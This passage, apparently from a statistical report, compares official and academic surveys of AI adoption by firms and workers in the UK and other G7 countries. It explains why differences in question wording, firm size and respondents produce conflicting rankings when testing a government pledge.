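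However, the BICS figure rose by only 8 points over almost the same period. In spring 2025 the two figures were close, at 18% in BICS and 16% in the adoption survey. A year later the adoption survey's figure was 6 points higher than the BICS figure.

Firm size explains part of the gap in 2026. BICS includes firms with fewer than five employees, which the 2025 adoption survey left out. If the 2026 survey kept the five-employee minimum, the fairest comparison is with a BICS figure between the 26% for all firms and the estimated 32% for those with ten or more employees. That would close some, and possibly most, of the gap.

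The difference in size would not explain why the adoption survey's figure grew so much faster, because it should have put that figure above the BICS one in 2025 as well, when it was slightly below. Including finance does not explain it either, since the first survey also included finance. People answering the phone in 2026 may have been quicker to recognise ordinary software as AI. Some of the wording of the questions may also have changed, since the researchers tested and piloted their questionnaire again before the second survey.

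BICS is the safer guide to the speed of adoption because it has more replies and took several readings during the rise from 18% to 26%, whereas the doubling in the adoption surveys depends on two readings. This disagreement makes the pledge hard to test. The share of British firms using AI rose by either 8 or 16 points in a year, depending on which official survey is right. A British Chambers of Commerce survey shows a larger rise still, from 35% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026).

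Measures of how heavily firms use AI also vary with the wording. In the 2025 adoption survey, 53% of AI-using firms said they used it "constantly", while in BICS a year later 10% said they used it extensively. A firm where one person has a chatbot open all day could truthfully say that it uses AI constantly but not extensively. The surveys were closer on staff numbers. In 2025, 21% of AI-using firms told DSIT that more than half their staff used AI, compared with 15% in BICS, where the use had to be part of daily work.

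### The UK Business Data Survey

The government's highest figure comes from the *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), which DSIT commissioned and published on 18 June. It found that 41% of firms that handle digitised data used AI for at least one purpose. Since 86% of firms handle such data, that is about 35% of all firms, assuming the rest use no AI.

This is 10 points above the BICS figure for December 2025, which the ONS collected during the same winter. Firm size cannot explain the difference. The Business Data Survey includes sole traders, and the smallest firms generally use AI less, so including them should have lowered the survey's rate.

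The gap is much wider among large firms. In the Business Data Survey, 82% of large firms that handle digitised data used AI, or about 79% of all large firms. The BICS figure was 44%. The Business Data Survey covers finance, education and health, but these industries cannot explain the gap either. Even if the industries missing from BICS made up 30% of large firms, and all of those firms used AI, including them would raise the BICS figure only to about 61%.

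The wording is a more likely cause. The Business Data Survey asked whether firms used AI for various purposes, while BICS asks which technologies they use. A manager may know that the company uses AI to answer customers without knowing whether that involves machine learning or a large language model. In BICS, many large firms were unsure how much they used AI, and people who are unsure may be more likely to recognise a purpose than a technology. This remains a guess, because nobody has asked the same firms both questions.

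The Business Data Survey's AI section was new in this edition, according to DSIT's technical report, *UK Business Data Survey 2026*. With no earlier figure for comparison, the survey can help to judge the level of AI adoption in the UK but not yet its speed.

### What the ONS plans to change

The ONS describes its measurement of AI as "a work in progress". It intends to keep developing the June questions on extensive use and staff numbers. It is also exploring how to measure AI's role in business processes, including multi-step work that AI agents do with little supervision. It has a new dataset that links employers with their employees, which it could use to study how AI affects both. It also wants to learn more about how households use AI.

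It has set itself a deadline of March 2027 to decide which AI topics to measure first, and aims to recommend by then whether an AI thematic account is feasible and worthwhile. A thematic account brings together all the statistics in the national accounts on one subject, such as the spending and output connected with AI. One difficulty is valuing free chatbots and the software that firms develop for themselves, since neither has a market price.

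The ONS is working on these plans with the AI Economics Institute and statistical offices in other countries. An AI account could show how much AI contributes to the British economy, which the current surveys cannot. It would not replace the surveys as a measure of how many firms use AI. The ONS has not proposed a common survey question for the G7.

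## How official firm surveys rank the G7

On official figures, the UK was level with Germany at the top of the G7 when Reeves made her pledge. In both countries 26% of firms said they used AI, and none of the other five members was above 19%. But the seven figures come from five surveys, which differ in what they count as using AI, which firms they cover and when they were carried out. The German figure was a year older than the British one, and the American figure came from a question that the US Census Bureau had rewritten four months before the pledge.

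### What each survey asks

Germany, France and Italy all take part in the Eurostat enterprise survey, which national statistical offices carry out every year with a common questionnaire. It asks: "Does your enterprise use any of the following AI technologies?" Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of AI adoption in Europe and the United States, give the list that follows:

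- analysis of written language
- speech recognition
- generation of text, speech or computer code
- recognition of objects or people in images
- machine learning for data analysis
- automation of workflows or help with decisions
- machines that move by themselves, such as robots and drones
- generation of pictures, video or sound

As in BICS, a firm that ticks any of these counts as an AI user. The survey covers firms with at least ten staff and excludes agriculture, mining, finance and public services. Unlike BICS, it asks for a senior person responsible for IT to respond. National statistical offices collect the answers in the first quarter of the year. Eurostat released the 2025 results that December (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025), so the newest European figures available in March 2026 described early 2025.

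Germany's AI adoption rate rose from 19.8% to 26.0% in a year, according to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026), a research note that uses Eurostat data. Italy's rate doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%, according to *Imprese e ICT* (2025) from Istat, its national statistics office. France's rate rose from 10% to 18%. Insee, the French statistics office, published its own analysis, *Le taux d'usage de l'intelligence artificielle multiplié par trois*, in July 2026, but the figures come from the same 2025 round.

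Two changes in 2025 make these increases less certain. The survey added the last technology on the list, so a firm that used AI only to make pictures in both years would count as a user only in 2025. Insee found that a quarter of French AI users relied mostly on a single technology, usually generative AI. If half of those firms used only picture, video or sound tools, the longer list would account for about 2 of France's 8 points. Germany also changed its definition of an enterprise, so its 2024 and 2025 figures cover slightly different populations.

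The United States surveys firms much more often. For the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the Census Bureau divides about 1.2 million non-farm employers into six panels and contacts each panel every 12 weeks, which lets it publish results every fortnight. From September 2023 it asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. In November 2025 it replaced those words with "any of its business functions". The first result under the new wording was 17%, which has no comparable earlier figure. Newer results were out by March 2026, and the US rate may have been somewhat higher by the time of the pledge.

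Canada's figure comes from the Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, which Statistics Canada runs every quarter. The survey asks employers whether they used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months. The old American question was limited to the same uses but covered a much shorter period. Canada's rate was 12.2% in the second quarter of 2025, double the 2024 rate of 6.1%.

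Japan's official figure is the hardest to interpret. It comes from a yearly survey by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications of how firms with at least 100 employees use communications technology. According to the OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025), the figure covers both AI and the Internet of Things (equipment that sends data over a network), but only systems for gathering and analysing data. A factory with connected sensors and no AI might therefore count as a user, while an office that uses a chatbot to write letters might not. The rate was 18.4% in 2024, up from 16.9% in 2023, and the ministry had published nothing newer by March 2026.

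| Country | Survey | What counts as using AI | Period | Smallest firm | Main exclusions | Latest result | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | BICS | Any of six listed technologies, or another | Now | No minimum | Finance, agriculture, energy, public bodies | 26% (March 2026) | 18% |
| Germany | Eurostat | Any of eight listed technologies | Now | 10 staff | Finance, agriculture, mining, public services | 26.0% (early 2025) | 19.8% |
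| France | Eurostat | As Germany | Now | 10 staff | As Germany | 18% (early 2025) | 9.9% |
| Italy | Eurostat | As Germany | Now | 10 staff | As Germany | 16.4% (early 2025) | 8.2% |
| United States | BTOS | Use in any business function | Last two weeks | 1 employee | Farms | 17% (November 2025) | None on this wording |
| Canada | Survey on Business Conditions | Use in producing goods or services | Last 12 months | 1 employee | Public administration | 12.2% (spring 2025) | 6.1% |
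| Japan | Communications Usage Trend Survey | AI or IoT systems that collect and analyse data | Now | 100 employees | Public administration | 18.4% (2024) | 16.9% |

### Where the UK comes

The next table ranks the countries by adoption rate and shows how much each rate rose in a year. The US figures for change are projections. On the old wording, the US rate rose from 6.2% in December 2024 to 9.25% in June 2025, and the projections extend that rise to a full year at the same number of percentage points per month.

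| Country | Level | Percentage-point change | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 26% | 8 | 1.4 |
| Germany | 26.0% | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Japan | 18.4% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| France | 18% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| United States | 17% | about 6 | about 2.0 |
| Italy | 16.4% | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| Canada | 12.2% | 6.1 | 2.0 |

The UK and Germany share first place on level of AI adoption. The UK ranks third on percentage-point change, but the margin of error on its rise is about 3 points, so the UK, France and Italy are effectively tied. The UK ranks fifth on proportional growth, ahead of Germany and Japan.

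The UK is still behind when growth is measured in log-odds, which partly correct for Italy's and Canada's low starting points. Its log-odds rose by 0.47, compared with 0.79 in Italy, 0.76 in Canada and 0.69 in France. If "fastest" means the quickest growth in a year, Italy has the strongest claim of the seven on these figures.

The 25% figure that was public on the day of the lecture would have put the UK one percentage point behind Germany, a difference too small to be meaningful. The ONS figure of 29% for June 2026 would put the UK alone in first place, but this ranking compares British firms in summer 2026 with German firms in early 2025.

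Choosing the wrong American figures would change the ranking much more. Much of the rise from 6.2% in December 2024 to 17% in November 2025 came from the new survey question. Someone who compared those two figures directly would conclude that US adoption had risen by almost 11 points and nearly tripled, making the United States the fastest in the G7 on both measures of change.

### Matching firm sizes and dates

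Britain's tie with Germany is partly a coincidence, because two differences in the data roughly cancel out. BICS includes firms with fewer than ten staff, which lowers the UK figure, but that figure is also a year newer, which raises it.

Among UK firms with ten or more staff, the AI adoption rate was about 32% in March 2026. That is 6 points higher than the German figure and would put the UK clearly first. But in March 2025, when German firms had just answered the Eurostat survey, the UK rate for firms of this size was only about 23%. This estimate assumes that the gap between their rate and the rate for all firms widened steadily, from 3 points in September 2023 to 6 points in June 2026.

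The next table shows the closest comparison possible with official figures. The UK's 2023 range comes from the two ONS surveys that measured AI use that year.

| Country | Firms with 10 or more staff, 2023 | Firms with 10 or more staff, early 2025 | Firms with 250 or more staff, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11.6% | 26.0% | 57% |
| UK | 10–12% | about 23% | 32% |
| France | 5.9% | 18% | 58% |
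| Italy | 5.0% | 16.4% | over 50% |

With firm sizes and dates matched, the UK was second of the four European members, about 3 points behind Germany and 5 ahead of France. From 2023, Germany and the UK each gained about 7 points a year, while France and Italy each gained about 6. Italy therefore leads on growth in points only in the latest year, when French and Italian adoption sped up.

Among large firms, however, the UK was far behind all three. In March 2025, 32% of large British firms used AI. A year later the share was 45%, still below the earlier German and French figures. Differences in minimum firm size cannot explain this gap, because both surveys define large firms as those with 250 or more staff.

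Either large British companies are slower to use AI, or BICS misses more of their use. There is good reason to suspect the second. Eurostat's questionnaire is meant for the head of IT, who should know a large company's software better than whoever fills in the BICS form. The government's Business Data Survey, which asked what firms use AI for, found that about 79% of large UK firms used it.

The lists of technologies differ too. BICS has no entry for text analysis, speech recognition or workflow automation. In France, text analysis was the most common technology, used by 56% of AI-using firms, and 34% used speech recognition. Insee found that a third of French AI users relied mainly on text analysis, mostly without any other technology. Some British firms that rely on text analysis would tick "large language models" instead, but those with older text-mining software might not count as AI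 users.

If BICS does undercount AI use among large firms, its figures for all firms with ten or more staff will also be too low, but only slightly, because few firms are large. In France, firms with 250 or more staff make up only about 3% of those in the survey. If the UK share were similar, and BICS understated AI use among large firms by 25 percentage points, correcting the error would add less than one point to the overall rate. If BICS also undercounts AI use among smaller firms, correcting for both could put the UK ahead of Germany.

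Large firms matter much more in a count of jobs than in a count of firms. AI-using firms made up 18% of French firms in 2025 but employed 59% of the workers in the industries covered. In French transport, 9% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 66% of the industry's workers. On the BICS figures, a ranking that weighted firms by employment would probably put the UK behind Germany, France and Italy.

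Firm size also explains Japan's surprisingly high position. Its 18.4% figure covers only firms with at least 100 employees. In France that year, 10% of all surveyed firms used AI, compared with 15% of those with 50 to 249 staff and 33% of larger ones. Japan would probably have ranked well below third if its survey had included firms with as few as ten staff.

### Using AI in production or for any purpose

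The American and Canadian positions depend above all on the wording of the question. Eurostat's survey shows how much the purpose asked about matters. In 2025, 20% of EU firms used AI for some purpose, but only 4% used it in their production or service processes. A furniture maker that uses AI to write adverts and check invoices counts towards the first figure but not the second.

Until November 2025, BTOS asked only about production, so the natural comparison was with the 4%. Bick and colleagues made this comparison for early 2025 and found that 7% of US firms used AI in production. Only Sweden and Austria had a higher rate in Europe. They concluded from this and a separate survey of workers that the United States was ahead of Europe overall. The comparison is little help in placing the UK, because the Eurostat survey has no British figure. It has no production figure for France either.

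OECD researchers found a similar pattern when they tried to put G7 countries on a common basis. When they counted only firms using AI in core business functions, they estimated that adoption in 2024 ranged from 1.9% in Japan to 6.1% in the United States. On the countries' own headline figures for that year, Japan ranked second, at 18.4%, and the United States sixth, at 6.2%.

Even the two production questions differ. The European questionnaire gives examples of uses, such as predicting when machines will need repair, spotting defective products and assembling goods with robots. The American one gave examples of AI technologies, including virtual agents and voice recognition. A consultancy that uses a chatbot to draft client reports might well have answered yes in the US and no in Germany, which would exaggerate the American lead. Two other differences have the opposite effect: BTOS includes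 firms with fewer than ten staff, which generally use AI less, and it covers only AI use in the previous fortnight.

Bick and colleagues also estimated what the US rate would have been if firms had answered the broader European question. Across Europe, countries where more firms use AI in production also tend to have more firms using it for any purpose, with a correlation of 0.86. They applied that relationship to the American 7% and projected a rate of 34% in early 2025, which would have put the United States 8 points ahead of Germany and first in the G7.

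When BTOS began to cover AI use in any business function in November 2025, only 17% of firms reported using AI, half the projected rate. The real gap is wider, because the projection was for early 2025 and AI use had grown since.

The economists considered three explanations. Firm size was not enough to explain the gap, because a similar one remained when they left out US firms with fewer than ten staff. The form of the question was a more promising explanation. BTOS asks one general question with a few examples, while the European survey gives firms a list that may remind them of software they had not thought of as AI. In the winter of 2023–24, a special set of BTOS questions that listed 18 technologies found more AI use than the standard question. The third explanation was that BTOS does not ask for the person in charge of IT to answer. Bick and colleagues judged that the new wording probably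 still undercounts AI use compared with the European survey.

Alternatively, the 34% may be too high. Figures from the old question were already rising during 2025, and at the pace of the first half of the year they would have reached about 12% by November. On that trend, the new wording added only about 5 points, an increase of about 40%, whereas in Europe the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it for production. Many American firms may already have been counting most of their AI use as production, even when it was for marketing or accounts. The Census Bureau apparently meant the old question to be broad, although its testing suggested that firms understood it narrowly.

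Both explanations could be partly right, but the available data don't show how much each contributes. The United States ranks fifth in the G7 if its adoption rate is the official 17%, but first if it is the projected 34%, which is above even the UK's estimated 32% a year later. The UK cannot reliably claim to lead the G7 on firm adoption while the American rate is this uncertain.

Canada's last place is also uncertain. Its 12.2% covers only AI used in production, and there is no official Canadian figure for AI use of any kind in the same quarter. On production use alone, Canada was slightly ahead of the United States, which was at 9.25% in June 2025. But Canadian firms were answering about a year and American firms about two weeks, so a firm that tried AI in January and gave it up in February would still count in a Canadian survey in May.

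### What the OECD and the G7 have compiled

The OECD maintains a database of technology use in firms, which looks like the obvious place to find a G7 ranking. It makes national figures more alike by using firms with ten or more employees and leaving out financial services. It does not change the questions that countries ask or bring their surveys up to date. In July 2025, the latest figures for the seven countries came from five different years or surveys:

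| Country | Source in the OECD database | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | Eurostat enterprise survey | 2024 |
| Canada | Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use | 2023 |
| United States | Annual Business Survey | 2021 |
| Japan | National Innovation Survey | 2021 |
| UK | Eurostat enterprise survey | 2020 |

The UK figure dates from two years before ChatGPT. Ranking the G7 with these numbers would mostly favour the countries with the newest data. A later OECD chart has 2023 figures for Canada and Japan, which are still too old to test a pledge made in 2026.

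In January 2026 the OECD reported that an average of 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024, across the member countries with data (OECD, 2026). The OECD gave no figure for the UK. The average grew by 42%, close to the UK's 44% growth in the year to March 2026, so British adoption was growing at about the pace that other rich countries had managed a year earlier.

The UK has dropped out of the Eurostat survey. Its last result in the OECD's database is for 2020, the year its transition out of the EU ended. The 2025 round covered all 27 EU members and five other European countries but not the UK, so Bick and colleagues had to use a 2023 ONS survey for the UK figure in their chart. Norway, Serbia and Turkey take part without being EU members, so Brexit alone does not prevent the UK from doing so. If the UK rejoined, or the ONS asked British firms Eurostat's question in the same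 months, the government could compare the UK directly with three of its six G7 rivals.

The OECD compiled a second set of figures for Canada's 2025 G7 presidency, which made AI in small firms a priority. It uses the latest national survey from each country, so it includes a recent UK rate of 20.5%, from BICS in June 2025. That rate lies between the ONS figures for all firms in March and September 2025, so it appears to include the smallest businesses.

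ISED published the figures in the G7's blueprint for small firms in December 2025, three months before the pledge. They are the closest thing to an official G7 league table. The last year with a figure for every country is 2024:

| Country | 2023 | 2024 | Percentage-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11.6% | 19.8% | 8.2 |
| Japan | 16.9% | 18.4% | 1.5 |
| UK | 9.9% | 16.1% | 6.2 |
| France | 5.9% | 9.9% | 4.0 |
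| Italy | 5.1% | 8.2% | 3.2 |
| United States | 4.9% | 6.2% | 1.3 |
| Canada | no figure | 6.1% | – |

In 2024, the UK ranked third on the level of adoption and second on percentage-point change. It was also third on proportional growth among the six countries with figures for both 2023 and 2024. Its adoption rate was 1.63 times its 2023 rate, compared with 1.71 times for Germany and 1.69 times for France. Germany led on all three measures that year, but Eurostat figures show adoption growing faster in France and Italy than in Germany a year later. A country can lose first place in a single survey round, which is a problem for a pledge that does not say when it should be judged.

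The G7 did not present these figures as a ranking. The blueprint warns in a footnote that "comparability is limited", and the OECD advises "great caution". For example, the blueprint puts adoption among large US firms at 7.2%, lower than its 9.25% for US firms of all sizes, so the two figures must come from different dates or surveys. For large UK firms, it gives a range of 13% to 28%, depending on the survey.

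### Is the UK comparable with Germany?

In June 2026, the government described AI adoption by UK businesses as comparable with that in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. The headline figures for the UK and Germany were both 26% at the time.

For Germany, the statement is better supported than that accidental match suggests. Among firms with ten or more staff, the UK was about 3 points behind Germany in early 2025. If Germany's adoption rate then rose another 6 points, as it had the year before, it would have reached about 32% by early 2026, the same as the UK estimate for March.

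German surveys that include very small workplaces also support the comparison. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*, found that 24% of German establishments used generative AI in 2025, up from 5% in 2023. Their survey, the IAB Establishment Panel, includes workplaces with one to nine employees, according to a chart from Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB, 2026). In February 2026, Zimmermann (2026), an economist at the state development bank KfW, put AI use among Germany's small and medium-sized firms at 20%. The BICS rate for all UK firms rose from 18% to 25% between March and December 2025, so both recent German figures fall within the British range. The three surveys define AI use differently, but their results show no sign of a large gap between the two countries.

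The statement is much weaker for large firms, where the official UK rate in March 2026 was still 12 points below the German rate of a year earlier. It is also generous to the UK in the comparison with the Netherlands and Belgium. Insee put AI use in the Nordic and Benelux countries between 33% and 42% in early 2025, at least 10 points above the estimate for UK firms of the same size. A year later, the UK had only come close to the bottom of that range, and Dutch and Belgian firms had probably moved further ahead.

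The next round of the Eurostat survey should provide a better test. Statistical offices in Germany, France and Italy collected the data in the first quarter of 2026, around the time Reeves made her pledge. If Eurostat keeps to the previous year's timetable, it will publish the results in the second week of December 2026. To match the UK's rate for firms with ten or more staff, Germany would need to reach about 32% and France would need to gain 14 percentage points in a year.

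## What executives and workers say when asked the same question

In the months before the pledge, two groups of economists each asked people in several countries the same questions. Both found the UK behind the United States but ahead of every other G7 country they covered. Bick and colleagues (published March 2026) surveyed workers in January and February 2026 and found that 36.3% of those in the UK used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 43.0% in the US. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026. They reported in *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026, revised in March) that 71% of firms in the UK used AI, compared with 78% in the US.

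Asking the same question in every country removes the main weakness of the official rankings. But the UK result is hard to reconcile with BICS, which put the share of UK firms using AI at only 26% in March 2026.

### What executives reported

Yotzov and colleagues used four existing panels of business leaders. Central banks run three of them, and Macquarie University runs the fourth, in Australia.

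| Country | Panel | Dates | Firms using AI | Executives' own use per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Survey of Business Uncertainty (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | November 2025 | 78% | 1.7 hours |
| UK | Decision Maker Panel (Bank of England) | November 2025–January 2026 | 71% | 1.4 hours |
| Germany | Bundesbank Online Panel | January 2026 | 65% | 1.4 hours |
| Australia | Business Outlook Scenarios Survey | December 2025 | 59% | 1.5 hours |

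The average across the four countries was 69%. In the three G7 countries, the economists weighted each firm by its number of employees, so a company with 1,000 staff counts 100 times as much as one with ten. The British figure therefore means roughly that firms using AI employ 71% of the workforce the panel represents. The Australian figure is unweighted, so it is less comparable.

The UK panel is drawn at random from firms with ten or more employees, and the typical firm on it has about 100. Recruiters telephone each firm to confirm an executive's position before adding them to the panel. More than 90% of the British respondents are chief executives, finance directors or other senior managers, compared with 70% of the American ones. Neither panel pays its members, which gives impostors little reason to join.

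The panels supplied nearly 6,000 responses, including about 2,500 from Germany, 1,000 from the US and 602 from Australia, which leaves roughly 1,900 for the UK. If these were simple random samples, the standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points on the UK's 7-point gap with the US and 1.4 on its 6-point lead over Germany. Weighting makes the true errors larger, but probably not by enough to change the order of the three countries.

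It is less certain that the panels are typical of other firms. Yotzov and colleagues show that sales and employment growth among American and British members closely follows national statistics, but they first rescaled the panel data to have the same average and spread as the official figures. The match is good evidence that the panels track changes in the economy, but not that their members use AI as much as other firms do.

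Bick and colleagues raise two more doubts. About 30% of firms in the American panel have at least 100 employees, compared with about 2% of all American firms. Executives also answered a question about their own AI use before one about their firm's, so someone who had just reported using Microsoft Copilot may have been more likely to say that the company used AI. Both problems could make the rates too high, but the second would affect every country, so it is less likely to change the ranking.

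Executives' answers put the UK ahead of Germany, but official figures weighted by employment would probably put it behind. The executive surveys are the fairer comparison because they used the same list of technologies and similar respondents in both countries. They also add to the suspicion that BICS misses a lot of AI use in large companies.

The executive survey's adoption rate for the UK is almost three times the BICS rate, but the two rose at nearly the same pace in log-odds. When the Bank of England's panel answered the same question between February and April 2025, the rate was 61%. It later rose to 71%, an increase of 0.45 in log-odds. The BICS rate rose from 18% in March 2025 to 25% in December, an increase of 0.42.

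The American and German panels had no earlier round, so this survey cannot show which of the three countries adopted AI fastest. The economists plan to repeat it twice a year from 2026, which would make it one of the better tests of the pledge. But 75% of firms across the four countries expected to be using AI within three years, only 6 percentage points more than were already using it. If they are right, the share of firms using AI will soon barely distinguish the leading countries.

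The executives made little use of AI themselves. Across the four countries, 28% did not use it at all in a typical week, 41% used it for up to an hour and only 7% for more than five hours. In the UK, average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year, and the share of executives who never used AI fell from 45% to 25%. American executives used AI for only about 18 minutes a week more than UK executives. This gap is approximate because the economists converted broad answers into hours, counting "1 to 5 hours" as three.

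### What workers reported

Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in the US, the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They collected about 5,000 responses per country between 21 May and 18 June 2025, and about 3,000 per country between 19 January and 2 February 2026. Respondents were aged 18 to 67 (18 to 63 in France) and had worked in the previous week. The researchers gave them a short definition of generative AI with examples such as ChatGPT, then asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

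The table shows the results for the five G7 members. WKO's *Chart of the Week* (2026), from Austria's chamber of commerce, gives the exact 2026 rates for Germany and France. The 2025 figures are the 2026 rates minus the reported changes, and they are ranges for every country except the US.

| Country | May–June 2025 | January–February 2026 | Percentage-point change | Share of work hours spent using AI, 2026 |
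|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.4% | 43.0% | 3.6 | 5.2% |
| UK | 32.7–36.3% | 36.3% | less than 3.6 | no more than 2.8% |
| Germany | 30.4–31.4% | 31.5% | 0.1–1.1 | 1.5–1.7% |
| France | 27.0–28.0% | 28.1% | 0.1–1.1 | 1.5–1.7% |
| Italy | 24.5–25.5% | 25.6% | 0.1–1.1 | 1.5–1.7% |

The United States had the highest level and the largest rise in percentage points. The UK had the second-highest level and probably the second-largest rise. It could have beaten the US on proportional growth, but only if its rate rose by more than about 3 points.

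Sampling error is unlikely to explain the differences in levels between countries. The UK was 6.7 points behind the US and 4.8 points ahead of Germany, and the standard error on each gap is about 1.3 points or less. The changes over time are much less certain. The American rise has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the rises in Germany, France and Italy are too small to distinguish from no change.

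The order of the questions also makes change harder to measure. In 2025, the economists first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI. A later experiment showed that starting with this question lowered reported use, possibly because some people guessed that saying no would shorten the survey. Bick and colleagues corrected for this by giving AI users more weight in the 2025 results. An error of one point in that correction would be about as large as the entire rise in Germany, France or Italy.

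The sample came from Bilendi, a company that recruits people online to take surveys. The economists set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education, income and region, and weighted the answers to match official labour surveys. Even so, people who join online panels may be more comfortable with new software than other workers are. The results were within 4 points of Eurostat's household survey for France, but differed from it by 9.9 points for Germany and 12.5 for Italy. Eurostat's survey does not cover the UK, so the UK results cannot be checked this way.

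A McKinsey survey shows a very different trend. GTAI's *AI Use Doubles Within a Year to 38 Percent in Germany* (2026) reports the survey's finding that regular use of AI tools at work rose from 19% to 38% in Germany between 2025 and 2026 but fell from 64% to 47% in the US. McKinsey's 2026 levels are fairly close to those of Bick and colleagues, so most of the conflict comes from the 2025 figures. A change in McKinsey's sample or questions seems more likely than millions of Americans having stopped using AI at work.

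The US led the UK by much more in time spent using AI than in the share of workers who use it. American workers spent 5.2% of their working time using AI, roughly double the British share and more than triple the share in Germany, France or Italy. That works out at about 12% of working time per American user and less than 8% per British user. If ministers care about how much workers use AI, this gap is worse for the UK than the 6.7-point gap in users.

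However, Yotzov and colleagues found no such gap among employees. In December 2025, US workers reported using AI for about 1.8 hours a week, and around 2,000 UK employees asked the same question reported about two hours. For someone working 40 hours a week, Bick and colleagues' figures come to about 2.1 hours in the US and at most about 1.1 in the UK. The two sources' figures are therefore reasonably close for the US but not for the UK. Bick and colleagues probably have the stronger comparison, because they used the same survey company and method in both countries, but the two-to-one American lead still needs confirming.

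### Why American workers were ahead

People in all these countries could buy the same AI products at similar prices, and the basic versions were free. Bick and colleagues therefore looked for differences in workers, firms and management.

They began with the make-up of the workforce. AI use is higher among younger people, graduates, office professionals and employees of larger organisations, so a country with more of these workers should have a higher rate. The economists estimated how strongly each characteristic predicted AI use in the US. They then calculated how much of each country's gap came from having a different mix:

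explained gap = (X_c − X_US) × β_US

Here X_c is the mix of workers and firms in a European country, X_US is the American mix and β_US is the strength of each characteristic as a predictor in the US.

The average gap between the six European countries and the US was 10.9 percentage points. Differences in workforce make-up explained 6.1 points of that gap, or 55%. Occupation, industry and firm size accounted for about two thirds of the explained part, and age, education and sex for the rest.

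The UK was the exception, because its rate would have been even lower with the American mix of workers and firms. British workers were therefore behind despite doing jobs that were, on balance, well suited to AI.

The best predictor of whether someone used AI was whether their employer encouraged it. Among workers whose employer provided no AI training or tools, 47% of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who weren't. According to Bick and colleagues, 48% of American workers received encouragement, twice the share in France and Italy. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. Together with the make-up of the workforce, it explained more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries, but only 67% in the UK.

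Employers who rewarded good performance and dealt with poor performance were more likely to encourage AI use. The economists scored management on three questions about pay, promotion and poor performers. An increase of one standard deviation in the score, a typical difference between workers, was associated with a rate of AI use 9.6 percentage points higher. The score no longer predicted AI use once they accounted for encouragement, tools and training, which suggests that good managers raise adoption mainly by promoting AI directly. Official data from 2023 show a similar pattern among British firms: 2% of the worst-managed tenth used AI, compared with 20% of the best-managed tenth.

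These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. An employer may start encouraging AI because staff already use it, and people who use AI may be more likely to notice when management encourages it. But the American lead over Europe was generally smaller outside work, which fits the idea that employers matter. Americans were 18% to 68% more likely than Europeans to use generative AI for their jobs, and 11% to 41% more likely to use it in their own time. The American lead also appeared only in workplaces with more than ten staff.

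AI training did not predict higher use once the economists accounted for encouragement and access to tools. That is awkward for the UK government, which plans to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. Training might still help people use AI well, which a yes-or-no question cannot measure.

If management is the main cause, the gap may be slow to close. Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* attributes better American management to stronger competition, fewer family-managed firms and looser employment rules, and these differences are unlikely to disappear within a year or two. But the UK may be able to progress faster than that implies, because encouraging staff to use AI costs an employer very little.

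### How 26%, 36% and 71% can describe the same country

The three British figures from early 2026 measure different things.

| UK figure | Dates | Who answered | What it counts | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (BICS) | 16–29 March 2026 | Whoever filled in the firm's form | Firms, each counted once | Any of six technologies, or another |
| 36% (Bick and colleagues) | 19 January–2 February 2026 | Workers | Workers | Generative AI for their own job |
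| 71% (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025–January 2026 | Senior executives | Firms, weighted by employees | Any of six technologies, or another |

All three could be true at once. Suppose an economy has 95 firms with ten employees each and five with 1,000 each, for a total of 5,950 workers. If 22 of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, then 26% of firms use it, but those firms employ 4,220 people, or 71% of the workforce. If half of those people and 50 workers at the other firms use generative AI, that makes 2,160 users, or 36% of all workers.

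Large firms employ a much smaller share of workers in the real British economy, so weighting can't explain the whole difference. According to BICS, 44% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in December 2025. Weighting BICS by employment would therefore raise its rate for all firms from 25% to at most about 44%, unless the very largest companies were far ahead of other large ones. That would still be 27 points below the executives' 71%.

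The list of technologies can't explain the rest either, because the executives chose from the same six as firms in BICS. The industries BICS leaves out, such as finance, can't explain it. Finance had one of the highest rates in the Bank of England's panel, at 86%, but the lowest rate, in hospitality, was still 58%. In construction, the panel's rate was 63%, while the ONS found 13% in June 2026.

Who answers the question probably matters more. A finance director who uses a chatbot every week knows that the company uses AI, but an administrator filling in a form about prices and staffing may not. The earlier question about personal use could have widened this difference. Executives who join a central bank's panel may also run more modern firms than those who don't.

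But seniority does not fully explain the difference. Eurostat's questionnaire is meant for heads of IT, yet its German rate was 26% in early 2025. Less than a year later, the rate in the Bundesbank's panel was 65%. For AI that generates text, Eurostat's rate was 9% and the Bundesbank's was 46%. Weighting and growth between the surveys would account for some of the gap, but it is so large that the executive surveys may well overstate AI use.

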